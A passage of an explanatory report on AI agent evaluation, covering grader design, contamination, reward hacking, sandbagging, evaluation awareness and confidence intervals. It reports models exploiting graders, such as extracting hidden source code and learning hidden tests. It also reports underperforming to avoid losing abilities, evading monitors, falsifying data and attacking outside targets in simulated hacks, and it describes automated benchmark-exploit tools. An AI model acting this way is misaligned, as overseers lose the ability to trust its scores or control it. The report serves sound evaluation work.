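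*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the grading methods, which the new version largely keeps. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and how much, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. If the model being tested has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. An AI model can also adapt the tests to the names in the patch, so that they don't reject a correct patch because of a function's name. This would help with cases like pylint, although a careless adaptation could make a test too easy.

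Task writers try to fool their own grader before they finish a task. They write a lazy or deliberately wrong solution to see whether it passes, then a correct but unusual one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but this is Cognition's own estimate, and outsiders would find it hard to check because the tasks are private.

FrontierCode 2.0 puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, a model should fix both. This closely resembles the hidden requirements that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench, except that a good engineer could infer the second bug from the code but could not infer that a function has to be called `get_annotation`. In some cases, reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an engineer could infer a requirement.

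One task in the first version shows how strict the standard can be. The task is to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer might well insist on fixing that, but someone who only needs a program that works today would call this a false failure.

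In Cognition's October 2026 results, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% on the new version of FrontierCode, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. A buyer comparing the two models would have seen a gap of about 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. The stricter criteria may explain part of this change, but the new tasks are also larger.

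Cognition's audits also found errors in the original projects' code, including a security flaw that Cognition reported to the maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. A fix is therefore not a reliable answer key just because real developers accepted it.

### Choosing a grader

Most graders use tests, a check of the final state, a judgement by an AI model, or expert review. They tend to make different mistakes:

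| Grader | Likely false pass | Likely false failure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Code that breaks an untested requirement | Correct code with an unexpected structure | Try a wrong solution and an unusual correct one |
| Final-state check | The right result with damage elsewhere | A correct result that differs from the stored answer | List every acceptable result, and compare what should not have changed |
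| Model judge | A confident or manipulative wrong answer | A correct answer in an unfamiliar form | Compare it with experts, and grade the same answers twice |
| Expert review | A bug that is hard to see without running the code | Good work that offends the reviewer's taste | Hide who did the work, use several reviewers and include known good answers |

Tests and final-state checks are easy to repeat and usually give the same result. They suit tasks with a definite outcome. A model judge can assess a report or code style, but Zhu and colleagues recommend testing its accuracy and consistency first. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was that the task couldn't be done.

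Expert review is the best way to check many claims about useful work, but it is slow and experts disagree. A developer might reasonably run tests on every attempt, have experts review a sample, and then adjust the score for the errors the experts find.

### Auditing passes and failures

Two quick checks can catch serious faults before anyone reads the answers. The reference solution should pass every task, and an agent that does nothing should fail nearly all of them. If the do-nothing agent scores 38%, as on τ-bench, the designers need to change the tasks or at least report that figure beside every score.

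The next step is to read a random sample of answers. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks. The audit could go like this:

1. Draw 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures at random. Drawing 100 from all the results together would give only about 20 failures.
2. Hide the grader's verdict and the name of the system.
3. Have two people judge each answer independently against the instructions, with access to the files and the means to run any code. A third person settles disagreements.
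4. Record the reason for each error, such as a missing test or a vague instruction.
5. Adjust the score, and look for other tasks with the same fault.

Say the reviewers find that five of the 50 passes are false (10%) and that ten of the 50 failures are (20%). The estimated number of real successes is then 400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2 = 380, or 76%. In general, if the grader passes a share P of the attempts, a share a of those passes are false, and a share b of the failures are false, the corrected score is:

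P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b

The score moved by only four points because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out. But the grader was wrong about an estimated 60 of the 500 tasks, which matters if someone uses the results to decide which kinds of work the agent may do. The estimate is also rough, because with five errors in a sample of 50, the number of false passes among the 400 could plausibly range from 13 to 87.

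Reviewers who have time to check only one group should check the passes if an inflated score would do the most damage. If the claim is that a system cannot do something, they should check the failures, since a single attempt wrongly marked as a failure could hide a successful attack. If the claim compares two systems, both need the same checks.

### Partial credit

Many tasks can be partly completed. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks models to rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that models typically pass at least 90% of a program's tests even when they fail the task. An engineer might finish such a program quickly, or the missing part might be the hardest.

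The pass mark can therefore greatly change a score. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which asks detailed questions about how large programs work, top models pass only 30% of the tasks when an answer must meet every criterion. The same answers could score much higher under a looser rule. Designers should choose the rule before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick one that gives the score they want.

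FrontierCode combines blockers with partial credit to avoid rewarding a patch that nobody would accept, but its score isn't the share of patches that are ready to merge. A model that clears the blockers in half of its attempts and averages 90% on those scores 45%. So does a model that clears them in 60% of its attempts and averages 75% on those. The second model produces more usable patches, so a buyer who mainly wants those should also ask for the pass rate.

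Suppose that in a test of dangerous abilities, a model completes 30 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. An all-or-nothing rule gives it zero, the same score as a model that can't begin. A skilled attacker might be able to complete the other two steps by hand, so evaluators should report how far each attempt got and which steps stopped it.

### Side effects and costly failures

Zhu and colleagues recommend that final-state checks cover what the agent should have left alone as well as what it should have changed, to catch side effects such as needless deletions. FrontierCode's limits on what a patch may touch serve a similar purpose. Some harmful actions leave no trace in the final state, such as sending a message and then deleting it, so reviewers may also need a record of what the agent did.

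Most benchmarks give every failure the same score of zero. In practice, an agent that stops and admits it couldn't finish may cost its user a few minutes, while one that reports success after deleting the wrong files may cost far more. Consider two agents that each attempt 100 office tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 95 |
| Harmless failures | 10 | 3 |
| Failures that delete customer records | 0 | 2 |
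| Cost at $20 per harmless failure and $5,000 per deletion | $200 | $10,060 |

A is a much better choice than B, even though B has the higher score. The company can tell this without an exact price for a deletion, because B's failures cost less in total only if each deletion costs under $70, which is implausible for customer records.

A separate limit on severe failures is safer than a single weighted total, as with HELM's safety scores. For instance, the company could require at least 90 successes and no deletions, and reject any agent that misses either target. Severe failures may be too rare to appear in 100 ordinary tasks, so testers should add tasks that give the agent a realistic chance to cause them.

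## Detecting contamination, shortcuts and deliberate underperformance

Reviewers need to know how a model got its results, because a score can be misleading even when the grader applies its rules perfectly. A correct patch passes whether the model worked out the fix or remembered it from training. A model that fails a hacking task on purpose gets the same zero as one that can't do it.

| Problem | How it arises | Usual effect on the score | How to test for it | What to do about it |
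|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw tasks or answers in training, or looks them up during the test | Too high | Ask the model for details it could know only from the answer | Report the score on tasks it hasn't seen |
| Reward hacking | The test offers credit for something easier than the task | Too high | Read the records of successful runs, and attack the grader | Close the shortcut and run the test again |
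| Sandbagging | The model has a reason to do badly | Too low | Change what a high score leads to, and read the model's reasoning | Treat the score as a lower bound |

If a model has memorised a hacking benchmark, its developer may add unnecessary safeguards, whereas if the model sandbagged, the developer may release it without safeguards it needs.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

Anyone can read the fixes and release notes for SWE-bench's tasks on GitHub, and AI companies train models on the same kind of material. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions don't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around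 version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized information about the tasks. It gave another model, GPT-5, each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it try different prompts over 15 turns to draw out that information. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much about the task.

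All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a login function from the task's ID and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and the fix, including line numbers, from the ID alone.

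This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised any model's score. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks each model remembered, and a model may be able to solve a task it remembers without relying on that memory. A model that can't recite a fix may still be contaminated. The interrogator may not have found the right question, and a vague memory of a function's name can be enough to pass an unfair test.

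If a developer knows which tasks a model has memorized, it can score them separately. Suppose a probe finds strong signs of memorization for 100 of 500 tasks. The model passes 95 of these and 300 of the other 400, so it scores 79% overall but 75% on those 400. The 75% is the better estimate of how it would do on new work, unless the 100 tasks are easier. The developer could check this by testing a model that hasn't memorized them. If that model also does much better on the 100 than on the rest, difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

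In February 2026, the same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The public tasks have been online since 2025, so newer models have had more opportunity to see them.

### Answers found during the test

An agent can also find answers while it works. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own history. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

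Ordinary web searches can have the same effect. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark that expects agents to derive results themselves. They judged 67% of the scores misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper the question was based on and copied its solution. The rate was similar for both models tested, at 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest.

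The agents broke no rule by searching. If a laboratory wants an assistant that can find and apply published methods, the higher score may be the relevant one. The score is misleading only as evidence that the model can derive new results. To support that claim, evaluators could block access to the source papers and rerun the test, though the model might still have learned some of their contents in training.

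### Private, new and sequestered tasks

The easiest protection is to make public tasks harder to train on by accident. OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and filter them out of their training data. Both methods depend on developers' cooperation, and neither helps with tasks taken from code that is already public.

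More reliable methods keep the tasks away from developers, but they also affect who can check the benchmark:

| Method | Protection | Cost for outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Only the benchmark's owner and chosen testers see them | Outsiders can't look for faulty tasks or graders |
| Newly written public tasks | They appear after the model's training has ended | Anyone can check them, but they may be out of date before anyone finds the faults |
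| Sequestered testing | A neutral host runs the models and keeps the data | Outsiders have to trust the host and whoever supplied the data |

Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to check them for errors. OpenAI was able to read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Nobody outside Scale AI can readily do the same for the 858 tasks the company holds back. A benchmark's owner could let an independent auditor read the private tasks, or publish a random sample and then retire those tasks from the benchmark. Testing a model through its developer's API also sends the tasks to that developer's servers, so they may not stay private once someone uses them.

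New tasks avoid contamination only for a while, and their scores are hard to compare over time because one batch may be easier than the next. Shao and colleagues also warn that new tasks can leave an old shortcut open. For example, if agents can read the answer file, replacing the questions won't stop them from copying the answers.

Sequestered testing is meant to keep tasks secret without leaving the benchmark's owner in charge of the results. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests all the models on the same data with the same metrics and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

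The programme is still very small, having begun with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests concern quantum dots, genomics and video events, so they can't help a company decide whether to release a coding or office agent. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Keeping a test secret makes memorisation less likely but doesn't make its tasks more like the intended use.

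### How reward hacking changes an estimate

Reward hacking can make a model look capable of much longer tasks than it can actually do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found reward hacking in some of the successful runs. According to OpenAI, counting only successes without reward hacking lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

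How to count these runs mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
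|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling runs in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting such a run as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

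METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could easily think that METR had based its conclusion on it.

Evaluators can get a better estimate by closing the shortcut and repeating the affected tasks. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. But evaluators should keep the original runs, because a developer that plans to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know that the agent takes shortcuts when it can. And in a test of hacking ability, breaking into the grader may itself be evidence of the dangerous skill.

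### The Berkeley study

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score highly on popular benchmarks without solving a single task. Their program scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and 73% on OSWorld, where people scored about the same in the original tests. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored about 100% on six of the eight benchmarks and 98% on another.

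The main weakness was poor separation between the agent and the grader. On some benchmarks the agent could influence the results that the grader relied on, and on others it could access the correct answers. The researchers exploited these flaws without needing a powerful model, so a high score on a badly protected benchmark doesn't by itself show that a system is capable.

The study shows that these graders can be exploited, but it doesn't show that any company got its published scores this way. Claude Opus 5's 97% on SWE-bench Verified may come entirely from working patches, even though a program that does nothing useful can score higher. Checking this requires reading the records of the runs or repeating them with a repaired grader. Buntz notes, however, that in 2025 METR found reward hacking in every run on certain tasks where the model could see how it would be scored.

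In May, Wang and colleagues described BenchJack, an automated version of their method. It looks for flaws in a benchmark and then writes a program to exploit them, using only information and actions available to a model in a normal test. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and identified 219 flaws. After three rounds of attacking and repairing OSWorld, BenchJack could no longer exploit it. This suggests that designers can fix many of these flaws with little effort, though a better attacker might still find a way to exploit OSWorld.

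Benchmark designers could catch some shortcuts before releasing a benchmark. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, covering topics from isolating the agent to making the scoring harder to fool. The checklist ends with a trial attack on the finished benchmark. A reviewer could ask for the results of such an attack on the exact version that a developer used.

### Checking whether agents used a shortcut

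Shao and colleagues looked for shortcuts in what agents had actually done. In July 2026 they published an audit of 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, including the Frontier Science runs. They call a result misleading if it meets three conditions:

1. The test made a shortcut available, such as a published solution or a hidden file.
2. The agent used it.
3. The grader gave credit for the result.

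An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it therefore doesn't count. The second condition has an exception for graders that give credit when the agent has done nothing to earn it, as when WildClawBench, a test of long agent tasks, gave full marks to an invalid submission from an agent that hadn't tried to cheat.

An AI model, GPT-5.5, judged each run from the task's rules, the agent's actions, its final answer and the grader's records. It had to point to specific evidence, and the researchers' software checked that the evidence existed. The share of misleading results varied enormously:

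| Benchmark | Runs audited | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106, chosen as suspicious | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130, chosen as suspicious | 10.8% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the two SWE-bench figures don't measure how common the problem is in normal results. The 23 misleading runs on Verified still show that agents sometimes take shortcuts on that benchmark without anyone building a special program to do it.

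To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues define a gap G:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five cases had suitable comparisons, and G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 across them. In one case that the researchers constructed, a predictable pattern in how the benchmark generated its problems gave away part of the answer, and using it raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. These cases show how bad the problem can be, but their average is not a valid correction to subtract from another benchmark's score.

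The AI judge also makes mistakes. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had done the work. The other three involved answers from memory, which the method isn't designed to detect. 94% of the judge's flags were correct, but only because copying was so common in the sample. With the same error rates on 1,000 runs, 50 of which involved copying, it would flag 38 of those 50 and about 158 of the other 950, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

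The judge did better on MLS-Bench, where it agreed with all 21 human labels, and an error rate based on 12 honest runs is very uncertain. Still, evaluators should use such a tool to select runs for human review, not to correct scores automatically.

### Checking individual passes

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) proposes checking each recorded score in four ways: rerunning the grader on the saved answer, tracing where the answer's values came from, comparing the agent's final report with what happened, and repeating the task five times. The results appear beside the original score, which stays unchanged.

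They tried this on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, and on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed when graded again, or could not be graded again | 34 | 24 |
| No sign that the agent had worked out the answer, or no verdict | 31 | 19 |
| Seriously false report by the agent | 7 | 12 |
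| Result changed between repeats | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Some passes failed more than one check. Many of the passes on Agents' Last Exam failed for reasons other than cheating, such as inconsistent results, which are a matter of reliability, so the 77% figure is not a cheating rate. The check on where answers came from is the most relevant to reward hacking, and 31 of the 84 passes failed it or got no verdict.

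Failing that check means that the researchers found no computation behind the answer, which doesn't establish an intention to cheat. When they planted correct answers in honest runs, the check caught 36 of the 38 that had no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's code had written out. On Terminal-Bench, it can't detect code written only to pass the tests. Agents could therefore learn to pass the check while still making up answers.

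These checks would be useful for the few tasks that decide whether a score reaches a threshold. They require saved records and a grader that outsiders can run, so a developer should arrange for both before the test.

### Testing for sandbagging

Contamination and reward hacking leave evidence in successful runs. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an unintentional one. A model may sandbag when a high score would interfere with its goals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to keep its abilities from being removed, so that it could continue to pursue a long-term goal. Apollo found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced this behaviour.

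One way to test for sandbagging is to give the model the same questions with and without information that a high score could have consequences it might want to avoid. If it gets 90% of them right without that information and 60% with it, it is probably holding back. If it gets 60% both times, the test can't show whether it lacks the ability or hides it every time.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 when the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead to unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. It scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task, so any underperformance on those questions was very small. But in 52% of the samples from one of the tests, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition.

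The difference suggests that the story about consequences revealed the test, so GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it realised that Apollo was checking for sandbagging. The results are good evidence that it could answer the questions, but weaker evidence that it would answer honestly if it believed the threat was real. They also help little in interpreting a score of 20% on a difficult hacking benchmark, because nobody knows what the model would score if it tried its best.

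Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. If a little training raises the score from 20% to 70%, the model may have been deliberately underperforming, or it may have learned quickly. Either way, the developer can't use the 20% to argue that the ability is out of reach. If the score hardly changes, deliberate underperformance is less likely, but the model might have resisted the training.

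### Evaluation awareness in recent system cards

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of behaviour as well as tests of ability. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Anthropic still considered the model safe but saw an urgent need for more realistic tests.

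Test awareness had become more common in models by late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which had three days to test the model in six simulated environments. At the second-highest level of reasoning, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra did so in 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much test awareness and the testing time was so short.

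OpenAI suggests treating such tests much like contaminated ones. One way to qualify the result is to remove the affected samples and see whether it changes. OpenAI did this in a larger test, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 real internal coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

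Astra's advantage therefore isn't explained by the awareness it put into words, though awareness it didn't express could still explain it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that less visible awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean either less awareness or better concealment. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted but guessed the test's purpose wrongly, so even a model that recognises a test may not behave in the way that makes it look best.

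Reasoning about grading can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that one experimental model's reasoning about grading was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. The results are less worrying if it attacks only when it is right about that. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

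Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy institute IAPS. That method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. The finding is based largely on cases where OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows that Astra has this ability but not that it tends to use it. Still, developers can no longer assume that a model's reasoning would reveal sandbagging.

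Evidence from outside planned tests can change a risk assessment. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing its mistakes, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because it might have learned to hide them. An ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better. METR believes evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

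## Measuring uncertainty and comparing a score with a threshold

A score can be several points off even when the attempts were honest and the grading was correct. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks it stands for, and the system might score differently if someone ran the same test again. A reviewer needs to know how large these errors could be before comparing the score with a threshold, the level of performance at which the decision changes.

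### Fixed tasks and the wider set

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST's report AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions the benchmark could have included. If an office has 40 standard forms and tests an agent on all of them, benchmark accuracy is enough. The online shop from earlier tests its coding agent on 200 old bugs to predict how the agent will handle new ones, so the shop needs generalized accuracy.

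Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same best estimate, but generalized accuracy is less certain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results for 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The test then shows that one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but doesn't establish that it is better at similar questions.

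Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance p that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method treats the question difficulties as random draws from a wider range, estimates that range from all the models' answers together, and averages over that range to get each model's generalized accuracy. In the NIST tests, this gave similar accuracy figures to plain averages but narrower confidence intervals.

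The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed, and could be misleading if those assumptions are wrong. The method also can't correct for a badly chosen benchmark.

The method can also show why models fail. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on simple tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Some table questions were much harder than others, and models were fairly consistent on each one. The argument questions varied less in difficulty, and models were less consistent on each one. A developer could identify the kinds of table question that models often get wrong and avoid using the model for them, but this would work less well for the arguments.

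### The standard error

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score would vary by chance. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share passed and n is the number of tasks. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample, so it applies to generalized accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Claude Opus 5's 97% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 0.8 points and an interval from 95.5% to 98.5%. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 has a standard error of 4.7 points, so its interval runs from 32% to 51%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

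The formula makes a score look too precise when tasks come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each written in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which makes the 2,500 questions about as informative as 700 unrelated ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled. SWE-bench has the same problem, since its tasks come from only 12 projects.

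Small benchmarks need a different formula for confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With fewer tasks, the usual interval can include impossible scores. If a system passes 19 of 20 tasks, the interval runs from 85% to above 100%. If it passes all 20, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%.

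None of these formulas covers errors that affect every answer in the same way. If evaluators use an AI model to grade the answers, the score also depends on which model they choose and how they word its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53–70% smaller than they should have been. Adding more tasks makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a score that may be wrong.

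### Comparing two systems

When two systems have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which calculates the difference on each task first and then the standard error of those differences. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for every system, and their difficulty is little evidence of which system is better. People often check whether the two systems' confidence intervals overlap instead, but that method doesn't use the task-by-task differences.

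Suppose agent A passes 400 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 385, a lead of three percentage points for A. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to 8.1 points, so B could be the better agent. Now suppose the agents got different results on only 45 tasks, of which A passed 30 and B passed 15. A paired interval, which compares the agents task by task, is 0.4 to 5.6 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

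A paired comparison requires each system's result on every task, but developers often publish only totals. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 has a completion rate of 41.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 has a rate of 32.0%. If both rates cover all 108 tasks, the unpaired interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 22 points. Task-by-task results might show which system is better, if they came from the tasks that Anthropic left unchanged.

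If the interval for the difference between two systems' scores includes zero, the systems may still differ, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A developer who wants to show that an update has done no harm should decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable. If the developer can accept a drop of two points, an interval from −1.5 to 0.9 supports the update, but one from −4 to 2 doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to test whether a model's behaviour has changed.

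### When nothing goes wrong in the test

A test with no failures still leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If a system fails independently at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that deletes no customer records in 60 tasks could therefore still delete them in 5% of tasks. The company in the earlier example wanted to see no deletions in 100 tasks, but the rate could still be 3% with that result. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week would make about 30 deletions a week, which would cost $150,000 at $5,000 each.

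This bound also requires the trials to be independent and similar to real use, so sixty runs of one task are evidence only about that task.

This kind of testing can't realistically show that a failure rate is very low. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure. A company that needs such a low rate has to prevent the failure another way, such as by not giving the agent permission to delete anything.

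### Variation between identical runs

AI agents often get different results when they repeat a task under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified with three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures (a setting for how much chance affects the choice of each word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

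Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can change a single word, which may then change everything the agent does afterwards. In one Django task, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

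The standard deviation between runs (σ) was typically 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points between two agents, evaluators need roughly 16(σ/δ)² runs of each. Detecting a two-point difference therefore takes about 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference about 36, so a two-point lead in a single run is weak evidence of an improvement.

Repeated runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. One agent in the study averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which includes both variation between runs and uncertainty from the choice of tasks. An unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.5 points, because the agent would still be tested on the same 500 tasks.

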